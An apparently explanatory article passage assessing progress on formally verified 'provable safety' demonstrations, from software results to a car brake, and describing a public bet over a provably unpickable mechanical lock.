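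That was a reasonable defence at the time. Almost two years later, the record is strong for software and thin for everything else.

| Demonstration | What it established | Physical process |
|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | Security properties of compiled code | None |
| HACMS, a US military research programme | Verified software withstood expert attackers | The software ran on a real helicopter, but the attackers were testing its security |
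| ACAS X | Which advice prevents a near collision, under stated assumptions | The theorem covers the motion of both aircraft |
| Car brake | A range of behaviour that covers the recorded stops | A real brake on a test bench |
| ARIA's pharmaceutical supply chains | Mathematical models based on interviews | Deliveries and stocks, with no guarantee announced so far |

Tegmark's team is also trying to verify the messaging app Signal, which would be another software result. The two entries that tie a guarantee most closely to physical behaviour, ACAS X and the brake, come from conventional control engineering. Neither involves an advanced AI system whose plans must be approved by a verifier, and no public demonstration yet combines such a system with a verified model of its physical surroundings. "Vaporware" is still a fair description of the complete architecture outside a computer, though it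 is too harsh for the tools.

The bet Hatfield-Dodds mentioned is about a much smaller demonstration, the mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. The opponent, evidently Goldhaber, staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. The opponent wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

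They added that the design must allow at least a thousand different keys and that the attackers must see it in advance. They did not say what counts as picking. One commenter suggested agreeing on this beforehand, since somebody might build an unusual device to defeat the lock, and another replied that a solid definition of "pick" was a large part of the difficulty. Someone else asked whether an electronic key that senses the lock and changes shape would count. Omohundro answered that any formal security claim holds only for a specified class of attackers. An arbiter from the team that runs LessWrong will settle disputes.

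Omohundro declined to bet but suggested a design. In ordinary locks, the part that reads the key also checks it, so a lockpicker can feel when a pin is in the right place. A lock could instead read the key's shape in one compartment and check it in another, so that nothing within the lockpicker's reach depends on the correct key. This would greatly simplify the world model, because the proof wouldn't have to cover every tool that might fit through the keyhole. The proof would still have to show that no force or vibration gets from one compartment to the other.

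Before they settled the stakes, Goldhaber put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project combining software with a physical device had started in the previous six months. At the agreed odds, the break-even chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Neither side had recorded an outcome by early December 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline. Hatfield-Dodds will win if no lock appears, but if nobody tried to build one, that result would be evidence of how little effort has gone into physical demonstrations rather than evidence that the proof is impossible.
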